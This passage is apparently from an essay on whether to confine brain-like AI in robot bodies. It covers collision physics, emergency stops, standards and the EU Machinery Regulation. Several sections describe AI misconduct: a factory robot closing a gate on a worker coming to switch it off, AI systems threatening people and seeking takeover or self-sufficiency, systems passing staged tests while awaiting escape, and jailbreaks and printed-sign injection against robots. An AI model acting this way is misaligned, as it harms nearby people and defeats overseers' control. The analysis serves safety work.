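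Byrnes looks to human instincts for a solution. A sympathy reward would make the system want its friends to be happy, but that reward alone could lead it to strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. He therefore adds an approval reward, which would make the system want people to think well of it. He hopes it would come to take pride in being honest and helpful, as many people do.

Byrnes doesn't claim that this would work. The system might sympathise with the wrong things, and either ignore people as we ignore bacteria or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He also worries that people may behave well partly because they could get caught if they didn't, which would matter less to a machine far more powerful than anyone around it. But he notes that Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years, stayed "pretty sane and humble".

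Resemblance to a brain is therefore not enough reason to let a machine move freely among people. The case would be stronger for a faithful emulation of a trustworthy person than for a system that shares only the brain's learning rules, but nobody is close to building such an emulation.

### Five ways a robot can hurt someone

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embodied AI* that an AI system without a body can cause harm, but not directly in the physical world. A robot can hit, cut or bump into people, and this can happen in at least five ways.

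A robot can hurt people by accident. heise online's *Malfunction* describes a humanoid robot that lashed out while hanging from a test frame in a Chinese factory. Engineers switched it off before it hurt anyone. A slow brain model would cause accidents by reacting too late. At the speed of Lu and colleagues' simulation, a robot walking at one metre per second would cover 6.5 to 12 metres before it reacted to a child stepping in front of it.

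A robot can also misunderstand an instruction. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it doesn't work out that the glass could fall and break. If its owner had told it to put the milk on the table, it would have followed the instruction literally, while a person would have known that the owner also wanted the glass to stay there.

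An operator can deliberately use a robot to harm people. Perlo and colleagues report that some commercially available robots are vulnerable to jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around the AI model's safety rules. They warn that someone could use this to make a robot set off explosives or run into people. Even without jailbreaking, an abusive partner could tell a household robot to follow someone from room to room, which a fixed camera can't do, or to stand in front of the door.

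An attacker could take control of a robot from a distance. Mint's *All alone with a robot* (2026) argues that hacking a home robot is potentially much more serious than hacking a smart speaker, because the robot has motors as well as cameras and microphones. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of the safety of AI with a body, examines how faults and attacks in one part of a system, such as its cloud data, spread and cause physical harm. The attacker may not need to break into the software. If a factory robot takes instructions from what it sees, a printed sign might be enough to make it swing a load over a walkway.

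Finally, the system might hurt someone deliberately because that serves its aims. For example, a factory robot that gets a reward for every finished part might close a gate on the worker who is coming to switch it off.

Recent videos of robots that seem to attack people are poor evidence that the robots meant to cause harm. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) reports that during a demonstration in China, a humanoid kicked the remote control out of its developer's hand and he dodged a second kick. In a Russian electronics shop, another robot made kicking movements towards a customer who had pushed it. According to the newspaper, the Russian robot's programming, its contact sensors or a remote operator could explain what it did.

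In a third case, a humanoid grabbed a student during a performance in Xi'an, and the company blamed possible interference from drones. According to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*, Gao Huan of Chongqing Normal University thought the likely causes were faulty motion control or too few safety measures on site, not "independent awareness". He thought the more important question was why the robot could still reach a person after it began behaving abnormally.

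His question supports limits on a robot's mobility, because they work even if nobody knows why the robot moved. Better training may prevent misunderstandings and better security may keep attackers out, but a strong fence protects the people outside it whatever the cause. The main exception is misuse, since an operator may be able to open the gate.

The second premise is true, then, but the danger of a body depends on what the machine can reach as well as on its mobility. Coefficient Giving's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* suggests that a system able to run biology laboratories on its own might already be capable of causing a catastrophe. Such a system might need only a few arms bolted to benches, yet it could do far more damage than a delivery robot moving freely around a city.

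### Supervising and stopping a machine that moves

One person can watch a fixed robot arm and cut its power at the wall. A mobile robot is harder to supervise and switch off because it carries its own battery, can go where nobody is watching, and often depends on a wireless connection. Mint describes a humanoid that lost its remote connection at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, fell on its back and kept jerking, so staff had to pin it down to switch it off.

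A robot can stop when it no longer receives messages, as the hobbyist's fly-controlled machine does after 500 milliseconds. A robot moving at the delivery robot's speed would travel another 0.9 metres in that time. But this doesn't help if an attacker is still sending commands, or if the robot makes its decisions on board and needs no outside commands.

The danger also depends on where the brain model runs. If it runs in a data centre, its operators can cut the connection without going near the robot, but the system could keep acting through another body. If it runs on a computer inside the robot, switching off the robot also stops the model, but someone may have to catch the robot first. Coefficient Giving lists how to monitor, confine and shut down AI systems with bodies among the questions that still need research.

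The third premise holds when a robot is compared with a fixed machine. But a robot is in some ways easier to stop than software loose on a network, because people can see it, it can't copy its body, and its battery runs down.

### The objection that no body is needed

If software is harder to stop than a robot, a capable system might cause the most harm without a robot body. Holden Karnofsky argues this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He asks readers to imagine a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can act only through the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and about a large number of AI systems without bodies for the same reason. Such systems could earn money, recruit or threaten people, rent computers under other people's names and operate robots remotely.

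His numbers come from a report by Cotra. They imply that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. This assumes that running a copy takes very little computing power compared with training one. That assumption wouldn't hold for early brain emulations if each one needed 20,000 graphics chips.

But software can do harm through a network without a body or intelligence. In May 2017, a malicious program called WannaCry spread by itself from computer to computer, locking people's files and forcing British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

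AI systems can also pay people to act for them. On the website RentAHuman, AI agents hire people for physical tasks. The platform claims more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), but sign-ups are weak evidence of how much work gets done. A reporter who looked for jobs there for two days earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), and The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* said the site was probably a joke. Other people may help for free. Coefficient Giving mentions several who became convinced that an AI system was sentient and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes.

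The objection is right that confining a system's body is not enough to make it safe. A system that can't move but has an internet connection, a bank account and a million users may be more dangerous than a robot in a kitchen. But mobility could still add to the danger.

### Independence from human labour

People who act for an AI system can refuse, make mistakes or call the police. Coefficient Giving argues that this is a protection, because the most dangerous physical actions require several people to cooperate. A system that depends on people to maintain its power plants and computers also has a reason not to harm them. Robots that could do these people's work would remove both protections.

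*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes the end point as a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. These systems would need robots to run mines, power stations and chip factories, and to repair one another. Cotra thinks AI would have to be self-sufficient to drive humanity extinct, because otherwise the machines would soon break down too.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon this could happen. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never does.

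They disagree partly about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, so better AI could make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands, and that robots break down too often. He also doubts that AI systems would have the unwritten knowledge of people who run complicated machines, such as those in Taiwan's chip factories. Cotra replies that AI systems could learn it through training or work it out by trial and error.

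Some arithmetic shows how much depends on durability. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. After ten years, they will have made

10,000 × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 10 million robots

That might be enough for Cotra, who speaks of needing millions of bodies. But if each robot lasted only a year, about half of the 10 million would still be working, most of them less than a year old. A self-sufficient system would have to keep replacing them.

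A weaker form of independence could come earlier. Lee accepts that an AI system could in theory run a society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots can do everything. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, while Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough if robots did most of the work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also expects AI-directed human labour to come before widespread automation. The people being directed could refuse, and Lee hopes they would.

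Robots that replace human labour could also help a human ruler. Perlo and colleagues warn that robots would make employers less dependent on workers and might even help someone carry out a coup. Robots under one person's control might obey orders that soldiers sometimes refuse, such as firing on a crowd.

The danger of an AI system becoming self-sufficient comes from large numbers of robots that can do varied work and repair one another, especially if one system controls them all. A single household robot adds almost nothing to that danger. Limits on a single prototype protect the people near it, but preventing a takeover would require limits on whole fleets and on the factories that make them.

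### What confinement would cost

The most obvious drawback of confinement is lost work. Perlo and colleagues expect robots to help people with disabilities and to fill farming and manufacturing jobs as working-age populations shrink. Reuters' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* says humanoid robots could one day meet an acute need in China, where the population is ageing.

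For now, little is lost by confining the system. Reuters found that government funding and manufacturing investment are far ahead of what humanoids can do outside rehearsed demonstrations. Tilton (2026), in *Chinese robot makers turn humanoid hype into useful work*, reports better dexterity and control but says fully autonomous general-purpose robots are years away. Lee adds that for most tasks a simpler machine can do 90% of the job more cheaply and reliably. As robots improve, confinement will mean giving up more, and the pressure to end it will grow.

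The learning a robot loses through confinement may matter sooner. Epoch AI, a research group cited by Coefficient Giving, found that the largest models for handling objects use only about 1% as much training computation as leading AI models in other fields. The main constraint seems to be a shortage of data, and robots working in many different places could supply more. Training in simulation helps, but a controller that works there may fail in a real room. Too much confinement could therefore make a robot less safe once it leaves.

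A brain-like system might also need human contact to develop good motives. Byrnes thinks people recognise whom to care about partly through faces, gaits, voices and soft touch. A machine that learned in a similar way could spend time with people while having only a weak, padded arm on a fixed base.

Confinement might also wrong the system itself. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* compares a sufficiently sophisticated AI to a child, whom we allow to grow up and exercise an adult's freedoms. It argues that we have no good reason to deny the same freedom to an AI with the same kind of mind. The argument is strongest for a faithful human emulation, which might experience confinement much as a prisoner does. A good virtual world would make confinement less harsh. People also lose some freedom of movement when they are a danger to others, so the argument supports regularly reviewing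 the limits more than removing them immediately.

Most of these drawbacks are smaller if builders relax the limits in stages. They could start with a simulated body, move on to a slow, weak arm and then to a closed area with trained staff, and allow each new step only after enough testing at the last one. This should work fairly well for accidents and misunderstandings, which tend to show up if the tests are varied enough. It works less well for deliberate harm, because a system clever enough to want to get out would have a strong reason to pass the tests. Karnofsky describes AI systems that mostly behave while waiting for an opportunity.

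## What existing robots show about the hazards and their limits

No emulation of a human brain controls a robot, so the evidence about physical danger comes from robots that run on other software. A robot's weight, speed and braking distance matter in the same way whatever software controls it, and so does the strength of the fence around it. Records of how often today's robots make mistakes apply less well, because a brain-like system would make different mistakes.

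### The energy of a walk and a fall

A robot of mass m moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of ½mv². For a 70 kg humanoid walking at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk human pace, that is

½ × 70 × 1.5² ≈ 79 joules

An 8 kg weight has about the same energy after falling one metre. A fall releases much more. If the robot topples and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, gravity supplies

70 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 550 joules

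or seven times as much. A person in the way wouldn't absorb all of it, since the floor and the robot's own frame would take a share. But the top of the robot would be moving fast. The end of a rigid pole of length L that tips over from upright hits the ground at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a pole 1.7 metres tall, that is about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour.

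Halving a robot's walking speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter but barely changes the energy of a fall. Making the robot lighter reduces both. NEO, a home humanoid from the company 1X, weighs about 30 kg. A robot of that weight would carry 34 joules at the original walking speed and release 235 joules in the same fall.

### Why an emergency stop can make a robot fall

The standard way to stop a factory robot in an emergency is to cut the power to its motors. Brakes then lock the joints of a fixed arm, and it freezes. A robot on four wheels also stays upright without power. A two-legged robot stands only because its software keeps correcting its balance, so if someone cuts the power, its knees fold or it topples over. Brakes in the joints don't solve this, because a robot that locks in mid-stride may still fall. The person most at risk could be whoever pressed the stop button,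 if they had to come close to the robot to reach it.

Engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on. A humanoid could use a category 1 stop to kneel or sit down before losing power, but this takes time and requires working balance software and motors. If either has failed, there may be no safe way to stop. A flat battery or a broken cable could also cut the power and make the robot fall, without anyone pressing a button.

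Moving to a safe position also requires the machine to understand its situation. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres.

### How much distance a robot needs

A robot can avoid hitting people by starting to brake while they are still far enough away. Suppose a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that safety engineers commonly assume. The robot walks towards the person at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows evenly to a halt over 0.5 seconds. The gap has to cover three distances:

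- the person's movement during the whole 0.6 seconds: 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 metres
- the robot's movement before it starts to brake: 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 metres
- the robot's movement as it brakes, at half its original speed on average: ½ × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.375 metres

The total is about 1.5 metres, which leaves no space between the person and the robot when the robot stops. Builders must also allow for errors in the measured positions of both, and for an outstretched arm that the sensors miss. With 0.1 metres for each error and 0.85 metres for the arm, the required distance rises to about 2.5 metres.

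Even that gap may be too small for a robot that can fall. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall could stop in time, lose its balance and still land on someone standing in front of it. To rule this out, the builder would have to add the robot's height to the gap.

Lu and colleagues' brain simulation would need 6.5 to 12 seconds to react, which would increase the basic gap from 1.5 metres to between 21 and 38 metres. An emulation that slow couldn't be responsible for avoiding collisions, so a separate, faster system would have to do it.

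### How hard a robot may push

Engineers limit the force of contact for robots that have to touch people or work so close that contact is likely. A 2016 international specification, ISO/TS 15066, sets limits for each part of the body for adults at work. For example, it allows 280 newtons (N) in a brief contact with the chest, and half that if the robot presses someone against a wall.

The specification also gives a simple model for turning a force limit into a speed limit. It treats the chest as a spring of stiffness k attached to a mass. The peak force in a collision at speed v is then

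F = v √(μk),  where 1/μ = 1/m(person) + 1/m(robot)

For the chest, k is 25,000 newtons per metre and the person's effective mass is 40 kg. With a 70 kg robot, μ is about 25 kg. If the robot walked into someone at its walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, it would produce a force of about 1,200 N, more than four times the limit. It would have to slow to 0.35 metres per second or less to stay within the limit. These figures assume a rigid robot, and one with padding or springy joints could move somewhat faster.

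Limiting a robot's force does not make it safe if it is holding something sharp. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments at the German Aerospace Center in which a lightweight robot arm drove tools such as a knife or a screwdriver into lamb tissue and artificial skin, with and without software that detected a collision and stopped the arm. Without the software, the tools went deep into soft tissue. The same arm can therefore be safe when holding a sponge but dangerous when holding a kitchen knife, which is a problem for household robots that people expect to cook.

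### Injuries from industrial and mobile robots

Most of the injury data come from factories. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which robots injured their operators. Of these, 355 were in manufacturing and 14 were in services and construction. These counts are weak evidence about which industry is more dangerous, because manufacturers also use 89% of the country's industrial robots. South Korea had roughly 300,000 industrial robots by the end of that period, so there was about one reported injury a year for every 8,000 or 9,000 robots.

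Larry Layne found 41 robot-related workplace deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of them, and many of the victims were doing maintenance. Fences protect people well while they stay outside, but someone eventually has to go in to clear a jam or repair a part.

A protective structure can also add a danger. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes the 1984 death of a man who worked with an automated die-casting machine. He was crushed between the back of the robot and a steel safety bar. He had 15 years' experience of die-casting and had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

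These numbers can't predict how safe a humanoid would be in a home, because most of the robots they cover were bolted to the floor and nearly everyone near them was a trained adult. Records for mobile robots in public places mainly describe single incidents. In 2016, for example, a security robot weighing about 140 kg knocked down a 16-month-old boy in a Californian shopping centre and ran over his foot. His parents said it kept going after it hit him. The manufacturer, Knightscope, said the boy had run into the robot.

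Mobile robots can also cause injuries without touching anyone. The news organisation Reveal reported in 2020 that serious injuries were about 50% more common in Amazon warehouses with robots than in those without. Its main explanation was that robots brought shelves to the workers faster, so the company expected each worker to handle many more items an hour.

### Humanoid accidents and the Figure AI lawsuit

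Humanoid robots have already hurt children at public shows. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, reports that a Unitree G1 was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang when a kindergarten-age boy leaned in close. The robot's spinning kick hit him in the abdomen, and he crouched in pain but reportedly had no serious injury. Lim also reports that in March another G1 hurt a child with a swinging arm during a dance in Shanxi Province.

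The robot was probably working normally when it kicked the boy. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers said it was working "as intended". It was carrying out a programmed routine and didn't react to the boy. A barrier two metres away would have prevented the accident. Software that stopped the routine when someone came near would also have prevented it, if the robot could break off a spinning kick without falling over.

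Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 N. If that is right, the kick was within the 220 N limit that ISO/TS 15066 sets for brief contact with an adult's abdomen. Limits for adult workers are therefore a poor guide to what is safe for small children.

A lawsuit against Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, concerns far greater forces. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued it for wrongful dismissal on 21 November 2025 (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI’s robot could fracture*, 2025). He alleges that he warned executives that the robots could fracture a human skull. The company dismissed him in September, days after what his lawyers call his "most direct and documented safety complaints" (Newsio, *Figure AI sued by whistleblower who warned that startups robots could fracture*, 2025).

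The complaint alleges that the F.02 model produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull in impact tests (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). It also alleges that a malfunctioning robot gashed a steel refrigerator door, though reports differ on how deeply. Figure AI denies the allegations and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance.

If the test results are as he describes, they show what the robot's motors can do, but not how often it would hit anyone that hard. Still, a humanoid strong enough for heavy work will usually be strong enough to injure someone seriously, so its safety depends on software or extra hardware that keeps it from using its full strength near people.

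### Robots that take instructions from AI models

Many newer robots use a language model, or a vision-language model that also interprets images, to turn a request into a plan. Researchers have tested whether these models recognise dangerous requests. Most of these tests use text and pictures, so they measure the model's judgement, not how safely a robot moves.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which draws partly on hospital reports of real injuries. An AI model gets a description of a situation, sometimes with a picture, and judges whether carrying out a given instruction is desirable. The researchers compare its answer with people's judgements. In some trials, the model also gets a "constitution", a list of rules to apply. The researchers tried Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, other rules written by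 people, and rules an AI model had generated and revised.

The model agreed with people most often, 84.3% of the time, when it used generated rules rather than no rules or rules written by people. It still disagreed on about one instruction in six. Some of those disagreements may be harmless, such as refusing a safe request.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested language models on tasks closer to everyday work with people. They asked the models how a robot should treat people from different groups, for instance how close to stand, what facial expression to show and whom to rescue first. They also asked the models to judge whether harmful tasks were acceptable or feasible. Every model failed, and some accepted instructions to take away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane.

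The study also cites earlier work on a robotics algorithm that identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races. That algorithm sorted pictures and was not used to avoid collisions, but a robot that relied on a detector with this bias to keep its distance would put some people at greater risk than others.

In SafeAgentBench, a set of 750 simulated household tasks released in 2024, even the most cautious system refused only about 10% of the hazardous tasks when given detailed instructions. One reason may be that danger in a home often depends on context. For example, a request to turn on the stove is normally safe, but not if a tea towel is lying on it.

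All of these models are now old, and newer ones would probably score higher. Better models would help with misunderstood instructions, but not with a fall, a broken sensor, or an attacker who takes control of the robot by bypassing the AI model.

### Physical safeguards and their gaps

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most were about physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity, standards or the effects on society. Builders already limit robots in several ways, but each leaves some hazards uncovered.

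| Limit | How it protects people | What it fails to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Fence or locked room | Keeps people out of reach | Maintenance, an open gate, work in homes |
| Speed cap | Shortens braking and softens collisions | Falls |
| Force cap | Keeps contact below the level that injures | Falls, sharp or hot objects, people frailer than the limits assume |
| Independent safety controller | Stops the robot whatever its main program does | People its sensors miss, robots that need their main program to stay upright |
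| Remote stop | Lets a person step in | Fast accidents, lost connections, a supervisor who isn't looking |
| Staged trials | Reveal faults while few people are exposed | Rare faults, later changes to the software |

An independent safety controller is the most useful of these for a brain-like system, because engineers can build one without understanding the brain model. It is a small, simple computer with its own sensors. If somebody comes too close, it stops the motors without relying on the main program. Engineers can test it thoroughly and estimate how often it will fail. A common rating for industrial robots, performance level d, allows between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. A dangerous failure means that the protection wouldn't work if needed, but it doesn't always lead to an injury. A million robots running continuously at that rating would have one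 such failure every one to ten hours.

This safeguard is weaker on robots that have to balance. On a wheeled robot, the controller can override everything else by cutting the power. A two-legged robot could fall if its power were cut, so the controller has to use the balance software to stop it safely, which makes that complicated software part of the safety system. The builder could give the controller its own balance software, separate from the brain model, but would then have to show that this software is reliable too. A robot with two arms on a wide, heavy wheeled base avoids most of the problem and could do much of the same work indoors.

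If a supervisor using a remote stop needs 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and press the button, the gap in the earlier example grows from 1.5 to 5.8 metres. Stopping the motors automatically when messages no longer arrive, as the walking machine with a simulated fly brain does, is suitable only for a machine that stays upright without power.

Ruling out rare faults takes many hours of testing. If a type of failure never happens in n hours, a tester can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n per hour. Showing that a robot fails dangerously less than once in a million hours therefore takes three million hours without a failure, or 125 days for a thousand robots working around the clock. The result also applies only to the software and conditions tested. A brain-like system that keeps learning would have changed slightly by the end of the trial, and there is no simple way to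 tell which changes matter.

### Standards for robots that balance

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and its latest edition came out in 2025. Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards* says that Part 2 of ISO 10218 now includes the contents of ISO/TS 15066 and refers to "collaborative applications" instead of collaborative robots. The new wording is sensible because the same robot arm can be safe in one job and unsafe in another.

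ISO 10218 doesn't cover a humanoid walking around a factory because, according to BSI, Britain's national standards body, it doesn't address the risks of mobility. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes machines that have to balance. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots but not robots in industry.

A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment on the text. According to ISO, it covers industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication in mid-2028. This timeline is more credible than Humanoid Liability's estimate of 2027 because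 Novanta takes part in the working group. Germany's standards body, DIN, lists a plan to adopt the text as a European standard.

Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access. It won't cover homes, shops or amusement parks, so it wouldn't have applied to the robot that kicked the boy in Xinjiang. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. A second part, on installing these robots and using them for particular jobs, will follow.

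### The European Union's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation has stricter rules for robots that act on their own. It will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. Its most relevant requirements are these:

- A machine whose behaviour evolves as it learns must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning.
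- A mobile machine that works on its own must stay in an enclosed zone or detect people, animals and obstacles near it. If the risk assessment calls for it, the machine must do both.
- Where such a machine needs a remote supervisor, the supervisor must be able to stop it and to see where it is moving and working. If the supervision system is off, the machine must not run.
- The machine must carry out its own safety functions, even when it has a remote supervisor.

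Emergency stops can't replace these protections, because the regulation treats them only as a backup. They must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". The regulation's general rules on stopping don't apply to a machine's travel, which has separate braking rules. Machines must also be stable enough not to fall over, and a power failure must not create a hazard. A two-legged robot can hardly meet those two requirements in full. However, where the state of the art makes an objective impossible, manufacturers must come as close to it as they can, so the regulation doesn't ban such robots outright.

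Some safety components use machine learning, such as a camera system that learns to recognise people. If their behaviour evolves, an outside body must assess them before they go on sale, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*.

In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, exempted machinery from most of the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act, which would otherwise have applied to it directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028 (Council of the EU, 2026). The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply without them for up to 18 months. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the aim is to reorganise manufacturers' duties, not to remove them, but the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

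A brain-like machine with unconstrained mobility would break the rule that limits a machine to a defined task and movement space. The regulation would also require its manufacturer to assess the hazards that could foreseeably arise as its behaviour evolved, and to do so before selling it. That is feasible for a warehouse robot that learns better routes between shelves, but nobody could list in advance what a machine might learn to do if it learned as a child does.
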